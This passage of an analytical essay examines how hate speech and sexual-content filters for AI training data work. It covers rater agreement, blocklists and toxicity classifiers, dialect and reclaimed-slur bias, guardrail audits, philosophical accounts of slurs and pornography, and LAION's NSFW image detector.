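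The low agreement score of 0.17 may reflect missing context more than the subjectivity of the question. Raters gave the same answer 94% of the time, but nearly every answer was "no", so chance alone would produce agreement of about 90%. Raters were also guessing at a fact outside the text, and they would presumably have agreed much more if they had known who wrote each post.

In *Deciphering Implicit Hate*, Botelho, Vidgen and Hale (2021) asked trained raters to label 5,000 tweets with images, and the raters agreed more on implicit hate than on explicit hate. They suggest this may be because their instructions explained implicit hate at greater length, or because a slur can be an insult or a term that a group has reclaimed, and raters often couldn't tell who was speaking. *BEEP! Korean Corpus of Online News Comments for Toxic Speech Detection* (2020) reports an alpha of 0.767 on whether a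 comment shows gender bias, higher than any figure in the table, but alpha fell to 0.492 when raters also had to separate other biases from none. Alpha was much lower, from 0.18 to 0.29, for questions about hate speech and offensiveness in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), a study of tweets about the European refugee crisis.

Disagreement among raters also varies with the subject of a post. *D3CODE* (2024), which compares judgements of offensiveness across world regions, reports the most disagreement over items that mention particular social groups. Yet raters can agree that a word's offensiveness depends on context. For *Identifying Offensive Expressions of Opinion in Context* (2021), three raters labelled 1,000 offensive terms with an average kappa of 0.73, and the resulting list classes 387 of them as offensive only in some contexts.

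A better version of this explanation is that implied harm costs more to label. ElSherief and colleagues found that crowd workers could separate explicit hate, implicit hate and harmless tweets moderately well, but that the differences between six types of implicit hate were too subtle for them. The researchers therefore hired three assistants and trained them on seven small batches, discussing the disagreements after each. The assistants then reached a kappa of 0.61, and 0.55 in a check halfway through the labeling. Untrained workers reach similar agreement on offensiveness for much less money. It's reasonable to infer that cost discouraged other researchers, but the agreement figures alone don't prove it.

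### Law and reputation

The law treats some kinds of explicit content much more strictly than others. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is illegal in most countries, so downloading a collection that contains them can be a crime. This is why LAION had to take its collection offline. Pornography made by consenting adults is legal in many countries, usually with limits on children's access, and separate laws cover images shared without the subject's consent. Possessing a dataset that contains slurs is seldom illegal. Publishing hateful text is a crime in some places, such as Germany, which punishes incitement to hatred, but the United States Constitution protects most of it. Dataset makers therefore have a much stronger legal reason to look for abuse images than to count slurs.

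Platforms have been under more pressure than dataset makers. As Rieder and Skop explain, a 1996 American law shields websites from liability for what their users post, and lets them moderate without losing that protection. Europe later moved towards penalties. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required large platforms to remove clearly illegal content, with fines of up to 50 million euros, and Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 allows fines of up to 10% of global turnover. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the German law pushed platforms towards automated moderation and encouraged academic work on detecting hate speech. That work had begun before the law, since ElSherief and colleagues list datasets from 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2016.

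Company policies influenced research more directly. Companies ban attacks on people for their race, religion, sex or other protected characteristics. Researchers turn these bans into instructions for raters, whose labels become a dataset that others use to test detectors or language models. Tonneau and colleagues based their instructions on Twitter's Hateful Conduct Policy as it stood when they collected the tweets. ElSherief and colleagues gave their crowd workers Twitter's definition of hate speech, and Botelho and colleagues note that their definition corresponds to those that Facebook, Google and Twitter enforce.

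Tests made in this way take some account of whom a post describes. Under Twitter's policy, an insult could count as hateful if aimed at a religion, but only as offensive if aimed at a football team. But a moderation policy applies to one post at a time, because the company takes down individual posts. It has no clause about people whom nobody posts about, or about a description that is harmless once but harmful when thousands of writers repeat it. It is fairly safe to infer that researchers who take their categories from such a policy will have no category for those faults either.

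Companies probably paid more attention to explicit content because it could quickly damage their reputation, though the evidence for this is mostly circumstantial. The Jigsaw researcher who founded the Perspective project told Rieder and Skop that "a healthy internet is a good internet for Google". A chatbot that produces a slur also makes an easy news story because a screenshot is enough to prove it, whereas proving that a chatbot describes women's careers less warmly than men's takes a study of many answers.

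Disappearing posts are an imperfect guide to companies' priorities, partly because some users will have deleted their own. Tonneau and colleagues found that five months after posting, 50% of adult tweets had gone, but only 20% of hateful ones. After adjusting for language and other features, they estimate that an adult post was 17 percentage points more likely to disappear than a neutral one, while hatefulness made no detectable difference. About four fifths of the adult posts that disappeared were in Turkish or Arabic. The gap was much smaller in the other six languages, at 24% for adult posts and 19% for hateful ones, and in the samples from English-speaking countries both rates were about 15%. Twitter's transparency report had presented hate speech as one of the categories it acted on most. Legal and commercial pressure certainly made companies talk about hate speech, but it seems to have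 had less effect on whether they removed it.

### Severity

The simplest defence of the early work is that researchers had limited time and money, and the worst material deserved attention first. An image of child abuse records a crime against a real child, and each new copy adds to the harm. Threats and organised harassment do damage that a travel article stereotyping islanders does not. Jigsaw justified Perspective partly by citing a Pew Research Center survey in which 27% of American internet users said they had decided not to post something after seeing someone else harassed. Tonneau and colleagues cite research linking online hate to attacks on refugees in Germany and to the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar.

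This justification is strong, and it doesn't depend on what researchers were actually thinking. But it doesn't cover all explicit content, because much of that content is crude without being dangerous. Tonneau and colleagues found that 38% of the tweets that the best detectors scored as most hateful (the top 0.5%) were merely offensive and targeted no protected group. Perspective's main score, as Rieder and Skop point out, estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. It doesn't measure severity, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that many readers miss. Jigsaw offers a separate score for severe toxicity, but Hartmann and colleagues report that later work mostly kept only the main one.

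Some of the most dangerous language is implicit. Scholars of genocide treat comparisons of people to insects or disease as an early warning sign, and ElSherief and colleagues classify these comparisons as implicit hate. Their example of an implicit threat, a demand to end all immigration by non-whites, contains no slur. Roughly two thirds of the hate in the tweets that Botelho and colleagues labelled was implicit, although they had chosen half the sample with search terms meant to catch covert hate. If researchers had set their priorities by severity alone, they would have studied some of this material early.

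Whether it makes sense to start with the most explicit material also depends on who or what is exposed to it. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that an ordinary Twitter user in 2022 would come across a violent hateful tweet about once every three weeks. A single such tweet can harm the person it threatens, so it makes sense to rank posts by the harm each can do. A language model, though, may be affected more by a mild remark in thousands of travel articles than by a vicious one that appears twice, and ranking training documents by how bad each one is would put those articles last.

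## Slurs: whether the offence lies in the word or in its use

Slurs are the easiest explicit content to search for, because each one is a fixed string of letters. But people write them in witness statements, history books, complaints about abuse and affectionate messages to friends. "Queer" used to be an insult and now appears in the names of university courses. Searching is enough if the offence lies in the word itself. If it lies in how someone uses the word, a search will flag all of these uses along with the abuse.

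### What philosophers think makes a slur offensive

Christopher Hom argues in *The Semantics of Racial Epithets* (2008) that the insult is part of what a slur means. On his account, someone who calls a person by a slur is saying roughly that the person ought to suffer certain kinds of discrimination for having certain bad qualities, and that they have those qualities because of their group. Racist institutions and ideas determine which kinds of discrimination and which qualities the word refers to, so a speaker's kind intentions can't change its meaning. Nobody deserves such treatment for belonging to a group, so a slur, like "witch", is never true of anyone.

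In *Slurring Words* (2013), Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argue that slurs are prohibited words, and that they offend people because using them breaches the prohibition. On this view, a slur could mean exactly the same as the neutral name for the group. The people it targets have the main say over what is prohibited, although Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) note in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* that it is unclear how many of them must object. But people don't ban words at random, and a newly coined slur can hurt before anyone has had time to prohibit it, so something other than the prohibition must already be wrong with it.

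In *The Social Life of Slurs* (2018), the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg argues that slurs are derogatory because bigots use them, rather than the other way round. On his account, a speaker who uses the bigots' term instead of the ordinary one signals that they are on the bigots' side. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger's related account in *The Pragmatics of Slurs* (2017) puts more weight on the choice itself. If a speaker knows a neutral word and picks the slur, listeners can reasonably infer that the speaker shares the attitudes that usually go with it.

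These accounts disagree about uses that aren't attacks. Suppose a gay man posts, "A man in a van called me a f—— this morning", with the slur spelled out in the post. If the insult is part of the word's meaning, he has done nothing wrong, because he reports the insult without making it. Under a strict prohibition, he has broken the rule just as the man in the van did. That seems harsh, but it explains why many newspapers print "the n-word" even when they report a racist attack. Nunberg's and Bolinger's accounts fall in between. Someone who reports another person's exact words has no neutral alternative, so using the slur reveals little about him. If "he called me a slur" would have done just as well, repeating the word in full reveals slightly more.

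Suppose the same man writes that he is glad to have another f—— in the office. This is a reclaimed use, in which members of a group adopt an insult as a friendly or proud name for themselves. Hom can say that the group has given the word a second meaning, but then a reader has to know something about the writer to tell which meaning he intends. Anderson and Lepore can exempt members of the group from the ban. Nunberg and Bolinger need no exemption, because a gay man who chooses the word is unlikely to be siding with homophobes.

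Counter-speech is speech that answers abuse, as in "Don't call my brother a f——". On Hom's view, this is again not an insult. On the prohibition view, it again breaks the prohibition, though perhaps excusably. For Nunberg and Bolinger, the rest of the sentence makes clear that the speaker opposes the abuse.

I think the accounts based on the speaker's choice fit these three cases most naturally, though the prohibition view better explains why some people wince at a slur even inside quotation marks. The dispute matters less for anyone building a filter, because under all of these accounts the word alone doesn't determine whether a use is offensive. Even the prohibition view, which comes closest to a list of banned words, has to make exceptions for some speakers, and a list contains no information about who is speaking.

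### What a blocklist does with a quoted slur

Suppose the post about the van is part of a long web page on street harassment, and the software that filters pages for C4, Google's cleaned web collection, checks each word of that page against its blocklist. The list includes this slur, and a single match is enough for the software to remove the whole page. It doesn't check for quotation marks or for who is speaking.

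*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version that went through every step except the blocklist. The blocklist had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed pages averaged roughly 1,400 tokens, against 430 for the others. This makes sense for a rule that removes a page for a single match, since a longer page has more chances to contain one. The list's makers wrote it to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete, where wrongly blocking a word does very little harm.

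Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 of the clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. Among words for identities, names of sexual orientations were the most strongly associated with removal. When the researchers checked 50 removed pages by hand, they found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several were about same-sex marriage or dating. So most of these pages were of the kind the list was meant to remove, but it also removed a lot of ordinary writing.

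The team also estimated each page's dialect, using a model trained on tweets matched by location to census data. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African-American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Part of this gap may result from the method, because the dialect model works from vocabulary, and some of the words that lead it to class a page as African-American English may also be on the blocklist.

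Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web data, but there is an argument for them. Without authors' names in its training text, a language model has little chance to learn that a word is friendly from one speaker and hostile from another. A developer might reasonably give up the friendly uses to avoid training a model that produces the word when talking to strangers. But deleting whole pages is a crude way to do this, and it can reduce safety too. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) mention earlier research in which removing toxic text from the training data made models worse at recognising toxicity.

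Some developers filter by source instead. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a first step that uses only a page's address. It drops anything from 4.6 million listed websites and scores the words in each address by severity. The post about the van would pass this step if it were on an ordinary blog, however many slurs it quoted. A website's address is some evidence of who wrote a page and why, but scoring its words too harshly could repeat the blocklist's mistake by excluding a site that had reclaimed a slur for its name.

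### What a toxicity classifier does with it

A toxicity classifier relies on word patterns learned from rated comments rather than on a list. If it gives the post about the van a score of 0.9 and the developer has set the threshold at 0.8, the software removes the post. A classifier could learn that a word following "called me a" is less likely to be an attack, but only if its training data contained enough examples.

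Jigsaw's staff met this problem in a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. It gave an unreasonably high score to "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the error to word counts in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If that was also true of the training data, the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was

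0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

A classifier that relied on this word alone would score well by guessing "toxic", but it would mislabel every comment in which a gay man used the word to introduce himself.

To correct this, the team added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to balance the words that had appeared too often in toxic comments. They measured the result by AUC, the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on made-up sentences about different groups and barely changed on ordinary comments. The method suits a word like "gay", which encyclopedia articles often use neutrally, but a slur would be much harder to balance this way because few encyclopedia articles use one affectionately.

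### African-American English

Some words that are offensive when outsiders use them are ordinary in African-American English. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) gave Perspective API pairs of phrases with much the same meaning. "What's up, bro!" scored 7% for toxicity, while a version in African-American English, which replaced "bro" with the n-word spelled with a final "-a", scored 90%. Phrases without slurs could also score high, as "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%.

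Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two popular datasets of labelled tweets. The classifier trained on the smaller dataset wrongly labelled 46% of inoffensive tweets in African-American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in White-aligned English. For the classifier trained on the larger dataset, the corresponding figures for the label "abusive" were 26% and 4.5%. That classifier also labelled as normal 30.5% of the White-aligned tweets that raters had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, but only 4.2% of such tweets in African-American English. Among people who had stated their own race, African-American authors were about 1.5 times as likely as white authors to have a tweet labelled offensive by the classifier trained on the smaller dataset.

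One possible explanation is that African Americans use the listed words more often. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) tested this in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. They trained one classifier on each of five datasets, then compared the results for Twitter users who mostly wrote in African-American English with those for users who mostly wrote in White-aligned English. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers applied negative labels more often to tweets from the African-American English group. One classifier labelled 17% of that group's tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the White-aligned group's.

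They then looked only at tweets containing the n-word with a final "-a", which was about fifteen times as common in the African-American English tweets. The gaps between the two sets mostly shrank, and a few reversed. The same classifier labelled 58% of the African-American English tweets hateful and 42% offensive, compared with 65% and 35% in the other set. It therefore flagged more than 99% of the tweets in both sets, so the word almost guaranteed a flag, and the rest of the tweet affected little besides which label it received.

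Spelling marks part of the distinction that these classifiers missed. Davidson and colleagues explain that the form ending in "-er" is generally a racist insult, though victims also quote it when describing abuse, while African Americans typically use the "-a" form innocuously. Other researchers have argued against ever labelling the "-a" form offensive. Davidson and colleagues reply that this avoids the question of how to label it when a white user says it to a Black user, and how far the answer depends on their relationship.

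The raters who label the training data face the same question, usually without knowing who wrote the tweet. In an experiment close to the hold-fixed test, Sap and colleagues had separate groups of paid workers rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweets, another was also told each tweet's likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. The workers answered two questions, and the table gives the percentage who said "yes" for tweets in African-American English.

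| What raters knew | Could offend anyone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The words were the same each time, so the judgement depended partly on what raters believed about the author. For "offends me", the effect of dialect alone was too small to rule out chance. The change doesn't prove that the lower figures are right. Three quarters of the workers who reported their race were white, and some may have softened their answers so as not to seem prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that information about the author can also feed a rater's prejudices. Ratings also vary with raters' own beliefs. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language matched the ratings of people with more racist beliefs better than other people's.

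### Reclaimed slurs

Dorn and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the speaker matters. They collected tweets that contained slurs for LGBTQ people but didn't seem derogatory, all from users who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They turned these into 109 templates and put eight slurs into each. Six transgender or non-binary raters then judged whether each post would be harmful if a member of the targeted group had written it, and if an outsider had. They judged 15.5% of the posts harmful from a member and 82.4% harmful from an outsider.

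The gap is partly that large because of the instructions. The definition of harm had eleven parts, and nine of them, including using a slur pejoratively and stereotyping a minority, applied only to outsiders. A member's post could count as harmful only if it made someone fear injury or defended an oppressive system. Raters who followed the definition would have produced a large gap whatever their own views.

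The differences between kinds of use are more informative, because the instructions didn't mention them. Raters were less likely to object to an outsider's post if it quoted a slur, recalled hearing one, discussed the word or the group's identity, or answered someone else's abuse. They also marked more of these posts as uncertain. Under a strict prohibition, quoting a slur would be as bad as any other use, and on Hom's view it would be harmless, so the raters' hesitation fits Nunberg's and Bolinger's accounts best. Raters were also more likely to judge posts by group members harmful when they applied the slur to someone else.

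Dorn and colleagues also tested five models from 2023 or earlier: Perspective, the open classifier Detoxify, and the language models GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. When GPT-3.5 saw only the text, it found 97% of the members' posts that raters had judged harmful, but only 18% of the posts it flagged were harmful. Flagging every post would have done almost as well. Telling it that the author belonged to the group and giving it four worked examples raised the figure to 31%, and LLaMA 2 improved from 19% to 40%. Both still flagged more harmless posts than harmful ones. The choice of slur explained at most 5% of the variation in the raters' judgements, but at least 19% of the variation in the three language models' scores when they had no information about the author. (The results are harder on Detoxify than they should be, because the researchers had picked tweets that it already scored as highly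 toxic.)

Some newer models do better, but only partly. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five systems on HateCheck, a 2021 collection of test sentences, and on its versions in other languages. The harmless sentences included counter-speech, mentions of identity groups, ordinary swearing and, in English, reclaimed slurs. The hateful ones contained no slurs or swear words, so a system couldn't pass by matching vocabulary. The table gives the results for English.

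| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| Word list (HurtLex) | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% |

The word list did worse than guessing because it flagged more than half of the harmless sentences and well under half of the hateful ones. The smallest Qwen3Guard flagged 52% of the reclaimed slurs and about two thirds of the counter-speech. A larger version made fewer errors of both kinds, whereas PolyGuard flagged nearly all the hateful sentences but also most of the harmless ones. Native speakers separated hateful from harmless sentences almost perfectly in English.

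Sabadin and colleagues all have ties to a company that develops detectors based on behaviour, so they have an interest in showing that detectors based on words fail. They disclose this, and used public sentences and openly available models. A more important limit is that the last three systems are built to check requests to chatbots rather than to moderate posts. These systems are also small by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence of how the strongest models of 2026 would perform.

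### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

A post that quotes a slur may go through two automatic checks, first a pretraining filter and later a guardrail, which is a model that checks prompts or outputs while a system is in use. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues audited both in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026). They split 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl into sentences and identified mentions of people by gender and region of origin. They then ran four filters and three guardrails. Two of the filters were word lists, one of slurs from the Hatebase database and the other the list of mostly sexual terms used to filter C4. The other two were classifiers, HateBERT, which was trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, and the classifier used for the Dolma training collection. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and an academic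 model called MD-Judge.

The guardrails agreed with the sexual-word list far more than with any other filter. The list's kappa was 0.50 with both Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, and 0.25 with Llama Guard. Sexual content is one of the things the guardrails detect, and the list is a simple way to find it, so this agreement doesn't mean that they work by matching words. The guardrails also caught problems that the filters missed. MD-Judge alone found 2,948 sentences with problems of representation or toxicity that had passed all four filters.

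The next table gives the percentage of sentences about each group that each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Sexual-word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
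| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that these systems over-flag transgender people and women. The figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the paper describes them as rates among sentences that at least one filter flagged. Suppose the sexual-word list flags 10 of every 1,000 sentences about transgender people and 10 of every 1,000 about cisgender people, while the other filters flag another 3 about transgender people and another 10 about cisgender people. The list's rate among flagged sentences would then be 77% for transgender people and 50% for cisgender people, even though it flagged both groups equally often. The guardrails tend to agree with that list, so their rates could differ for the same reason.

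The published numbers don't fully fit this description either. If every sentence in the set had triggered at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender people they add up to 77.3%. The paper also gives a combined total of 308,308 sentences, although its 72,659 flagged and 257,210 unflagged sentences add up to 329,869. It's fairly safe to say that sexual vocabulary plays a larger part in the flagged sentences about transgender people, but it's still unknown how much text about them the filters would remove from a training set.

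The most extreme figures are for Central America. The sexual-word list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning the region, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%, while the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1% and HateBERT 0.4%. The paper doesn't report how many sentences these were, only that every region it analysed had at least 50. Rates this close to 100% could come from a single website repeating the same sexual advert with a nationality in it. The error ranges treat each sentence as independent, so they wouldn't reveal such repetition. Without a count of the sentences and the sites they came from, these figures aren't sound evidence of how filters treat Central Americans.

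For comparison, two linguistics undergraduates read 500 of the sentences and said whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept came from a piece of criticism that praises two characters and describes one with a slur for lesbians. The students gave hate speech or discrimination as a reason for removal in 14 cases, fewer than for sexualised adverts (41) or invitations to risky behaviour (35).

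The researchers deliberately included extra sentences on which the systems disagreed, which are likely to be harder than average, so the 88.5% isn't an error rate for filters in general. The students agreed on 85% of the sentences, for a kappa of 0.46, and their reasons sometimes conflicted. One advert for sex work counted as a case for removal because it treated the women as commodities, and another as a case for keeping because sex workers might otherwise go unrepresented. Two readers can show that people often disagree with these systems, but measuring how often would require a larger and more varied group.

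### The 2025 benchmark of seven filters

An earlier study avoids the audit's main problem by counting removals as a share of all mentions. Stranisci and Hardmeier identified named people in five samples of Common Crawl, about 128,000 mentions per sample, and looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. They use "post-colonial" for people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans. They then applied seven filters. The first five detect harmful content, and the last two keep text that resembles a trusted source. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

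| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual-word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity Check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Similar to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
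| Similar to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The sexual-word list removed women almost twice as often as men, which supports the direction of the audit's finding about women. This support isn't independent, because the studies share an author and drew on the same Common Crawl release. The benchmark has no figures for transgender people. Part of the gap comes from the women's occupations. Among Western women, "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation in the flagged sentences, though it wasn't among the five most common overall. The developers presumably wanted some of those removals.

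The filters had little else in common. Profanity Check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. The slur list's five most frequent matches included "slave", "blacks" and "married to", so many of its removals can't have involved a slur. The two similarity filters removed far more text, but they couldn't replace a search for abuse. The one based on Reddit kept 69% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful, compared with 55% of all sentences.

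The benchmark removed one sentence at a time, but C4's rule removes the whole page, including any mentions of other people. Most of the percentages for the five harm filters are small, and a developer might reasonably accept losing 4% of the mentions of Western women, but those percentages don't include the other mentions lost with each page.

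## Pornographic images: nudity, consent and intended use

Most filters for sexual images detect bare skin and sexual acts, much as a blocklist detects listed words. People often object to such images for other reasons. They may object that someone made a picture to arouse strangers, that it presents a woman as a mere body, or that she never agreed to its release. A nude photograph can have all or none of these faults, and a photograph of someone fully dressed can have them too.

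### Nudity, pornography and objectification

Nudity is an internal feature of an image. People can disagree about how much skin counts as nudity, but once they agree on a rule, they can apply it without knowing where the image came from.

Pornography is harder to define. In *What Is Pornography?*, the philosopher Rea (2001) begins with a nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe. When it appeared in a calendar in the late 1940s, people considered it pornographic and two states banned it. *Life* magazine printed the same photograph in 1996, and few people would call that issue pornographic. Rea concludes that being pornography "isn't an intrinsic property of anything". He argues that, like being money, it depends on how people can be expected to treat an object.

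By his definition, a person uses something as pornography if they want its content to arouse or gratify them sexually and would otherwise have little interest in it. It doesn't count if they look partly because they believe the content is meant to bring them closer to the person it shows. Something *is* pornography if it is reasonable to believe that most of its intended audience will use it this way.

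On Rea's account, a picture doesn't become pornography just because some viewers use it that way. He mentions the old joke about American boys and the Sears catalogue, which wasn't pornography despite their interest. The maker's motive doesn't matter either. Rea imagines a businessman who lets a computer choose the most profitable product for an island, and the computer starts publishing something like *Penthouse*. Nobody meant to arouse anyone, but the magazine is still pornography. Pornography doesn't even have to include nudity. On another imaginary island, where people find shoes intensely arousing, a magazine full of shoes would qualify.

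The clause about closeness excludes photographs that a wife has taken for her husband. If he then charges the neighbours to see them, Rea holds that they still aren't pornography, because she meant them only for him. This follows from the definition, but it means that his betrayal of her, the worst thing in the story, doesn't affect whether the photographs count as pornography.

Sonderholm (2007), in *Having Fun with the Periodic Table*, challenges Rea's definition with an example that fits it but that people wouldn't ordinarily call pornography. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pornography and Censorship* describes a different approach, in which calling a work pornographic partly means that it is bad, whatever its producers intended. A definition based only on sexual explicitness would be internal, but it would include the surgeon's textbook as well as *Hustler*.

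American obscenity law uses a test that the Supreme Court set out in *Miller v. California* in 1973. A work is obscene only if it meets three conditions. First, the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, shameful or morbid) interest in sex. Second, it shows sexual conduct, as state law defines it, in a patently offensive way. Third, as a whole it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Most pornography doesn't meet all three conditions, so it is legal for adults.

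The test depends on community standards, which an image doesn't show and which vary from place to place, so the same film could be obscene in one state and legal in another. The test also applies to the whole work, whereas a training set may contain one photograph without the rest of the magazine. In 1966 the Court held that material aimed at a particular sexual minority should be judged by whether it appeals to that group's prurient interest. In another case that year, it allowed courts to consider whether the seller had advertised the material as titillating.

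In *Objectification* (1995), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists seven ways of treating a person as an object: using them as a tool, denying that they can make their own decisions, treating them as passive, treating them as interchangeable with others, treating them as something one may damage or break into, treating them as property, and ignoring their feelings and experiences. She doesn't think all of these are always wrong. Someone who uses a lover's stomach as a pillow briefly treats it as a thing, but this is harmless if the lover doesn't mind and the two otherwise respect each other. The philosopher Rae Langton later added three more: reducing a person to their body, reducing them to their appearance, and treating them as if they couldn't speak.

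| Notion | Depends on the maker? | Depends on the audience? | Depends on the subject's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | No | No | No |
| Pornography (Rea) | Only through the choice of audience | Yes, the intended one | No |
| Obscenity (*Miller*) | Sometimes, through advertising | Yes, mainly through community standards | No |
| Objectification (Nussbaum) | Yes | Yes | Often |

### How a nudity detector works

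LAION, the group behind the LAION-5B dataset, built a detector for "not safe for work" (NSFW) images and published its scores alongside the dataset's image links. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) explains how they did it.

Training a detector requires labelled examples, and labelling hundreds of thousands of pictures by hand is slow. The team used CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and phrases into embeddings, with a picture's embedding close to that of a caption that fits it. They chose keywords for five categories and collected pictures from LAION-400M whose embeddings were close to those of the keywords. After they added some pictures from two art collections, they had about 370,000 "neutral" pictures, 208,000 of "porn", 39,000 of "drawing", 38,000 of "sexy" and 28,000 of "hentai", meaning pornographic drawings in a Japanese style. Most of the labels came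 from CLIP's associations, without a person judging each picture. If CLIP wrongly associated some group of women with pornography, the detector could learn the same mistake.

The first version sorted pictures into the five categories and treated "neutral" and "drawing" as safe. The team then moved to a simpler design that starts from CLIP's embedding of a picture, a list of 768 numbers. According to NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.models.nsfw*, which documents a copy of the detector, four layers of arithmetic reduce these to a single number *z*. A final step turns *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

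score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Training adjusts the roughly 214,000 weights in those layers so that unsafe examples score close to 1 and safe ones close to 0.

Schuhmann and colleagues tested the first version on 1,000 hand-checked images from each category. It caught 96.45% of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the safe ones. On the open web, where most pictures are harmless, false alarms could outnumber correct flags. If 2% of a million web images were sexual, the detector would correctly flag about 19,300 images and wrongly flag about 78,000, so four in five flagged images would be harmless. The later version must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of images, since LAION reports that only 3% of the whole collection was flagged. LAION also reports that the later version was 96.1% accurate on 3,000 hand-labelled images, a figure that *Into the LAION's Den* repeats.

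The developer then has to choose a threshold. For Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator from 2022, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives a threshold of 0.1 and calls it conservative. If the scores were accurate probabilities, nine in ten of the images that scored exactly 0.1 would be harmless. Users protested the loss of nudes. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*, the company's head, Emad Mostaque, replied that no critic had explained why it should publish a model that included both sexual images and images of children. He was worried about the combination because a generator can merge what it has learned from separate pictures, even if each is legal. Two weeks later the company released version 2.1, which it had trained further on images that scored up to 0.98. It said the stricter filter had removed too many pictures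 of people.

The categories used to label images also cause problems. In *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification*, Akyon and Temizel (2023) tested the first version of LAION's detector on other labelled collections. They measured F1, which combines the share of relevant images a detector finds with the share of its labels that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The detector scored 0.97 on a collection divided only into "safe" and "adult", but 0.62 on the "sexy" category of a more detailed one. Part of the problem is that "sexy" has no agreed definition. One collection uses it for explicit nudity as well as bikinis, lingerie and cleavage, while another excludes explicit nudity. Akyon and Temizel want finer labels because some settings allow partial nudity while others prohibit even lingerie. Finer labels would help developers apply a rule, but the choice of rule would still depend on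 the setting.

LAION's detector remains in use. NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter* describes a version in the company's 2026 toolkit for preparing training data.

### Four hard cases

A photograph of a patient's bare chest in a dermatology textbook isn't pornography by Rea's definition, because the readers want to learn to recognise a rash, and it isn't obscene, because it has scientific value. LAION's detector has no medical category, so a threshold as low as 0.1 could remove the photograph for a slight resemblance to pornography. If someone copied the photograph onto a pornographic website, Rea would judge the copy separately, by its own intended audience, but the detector would give both the same score.

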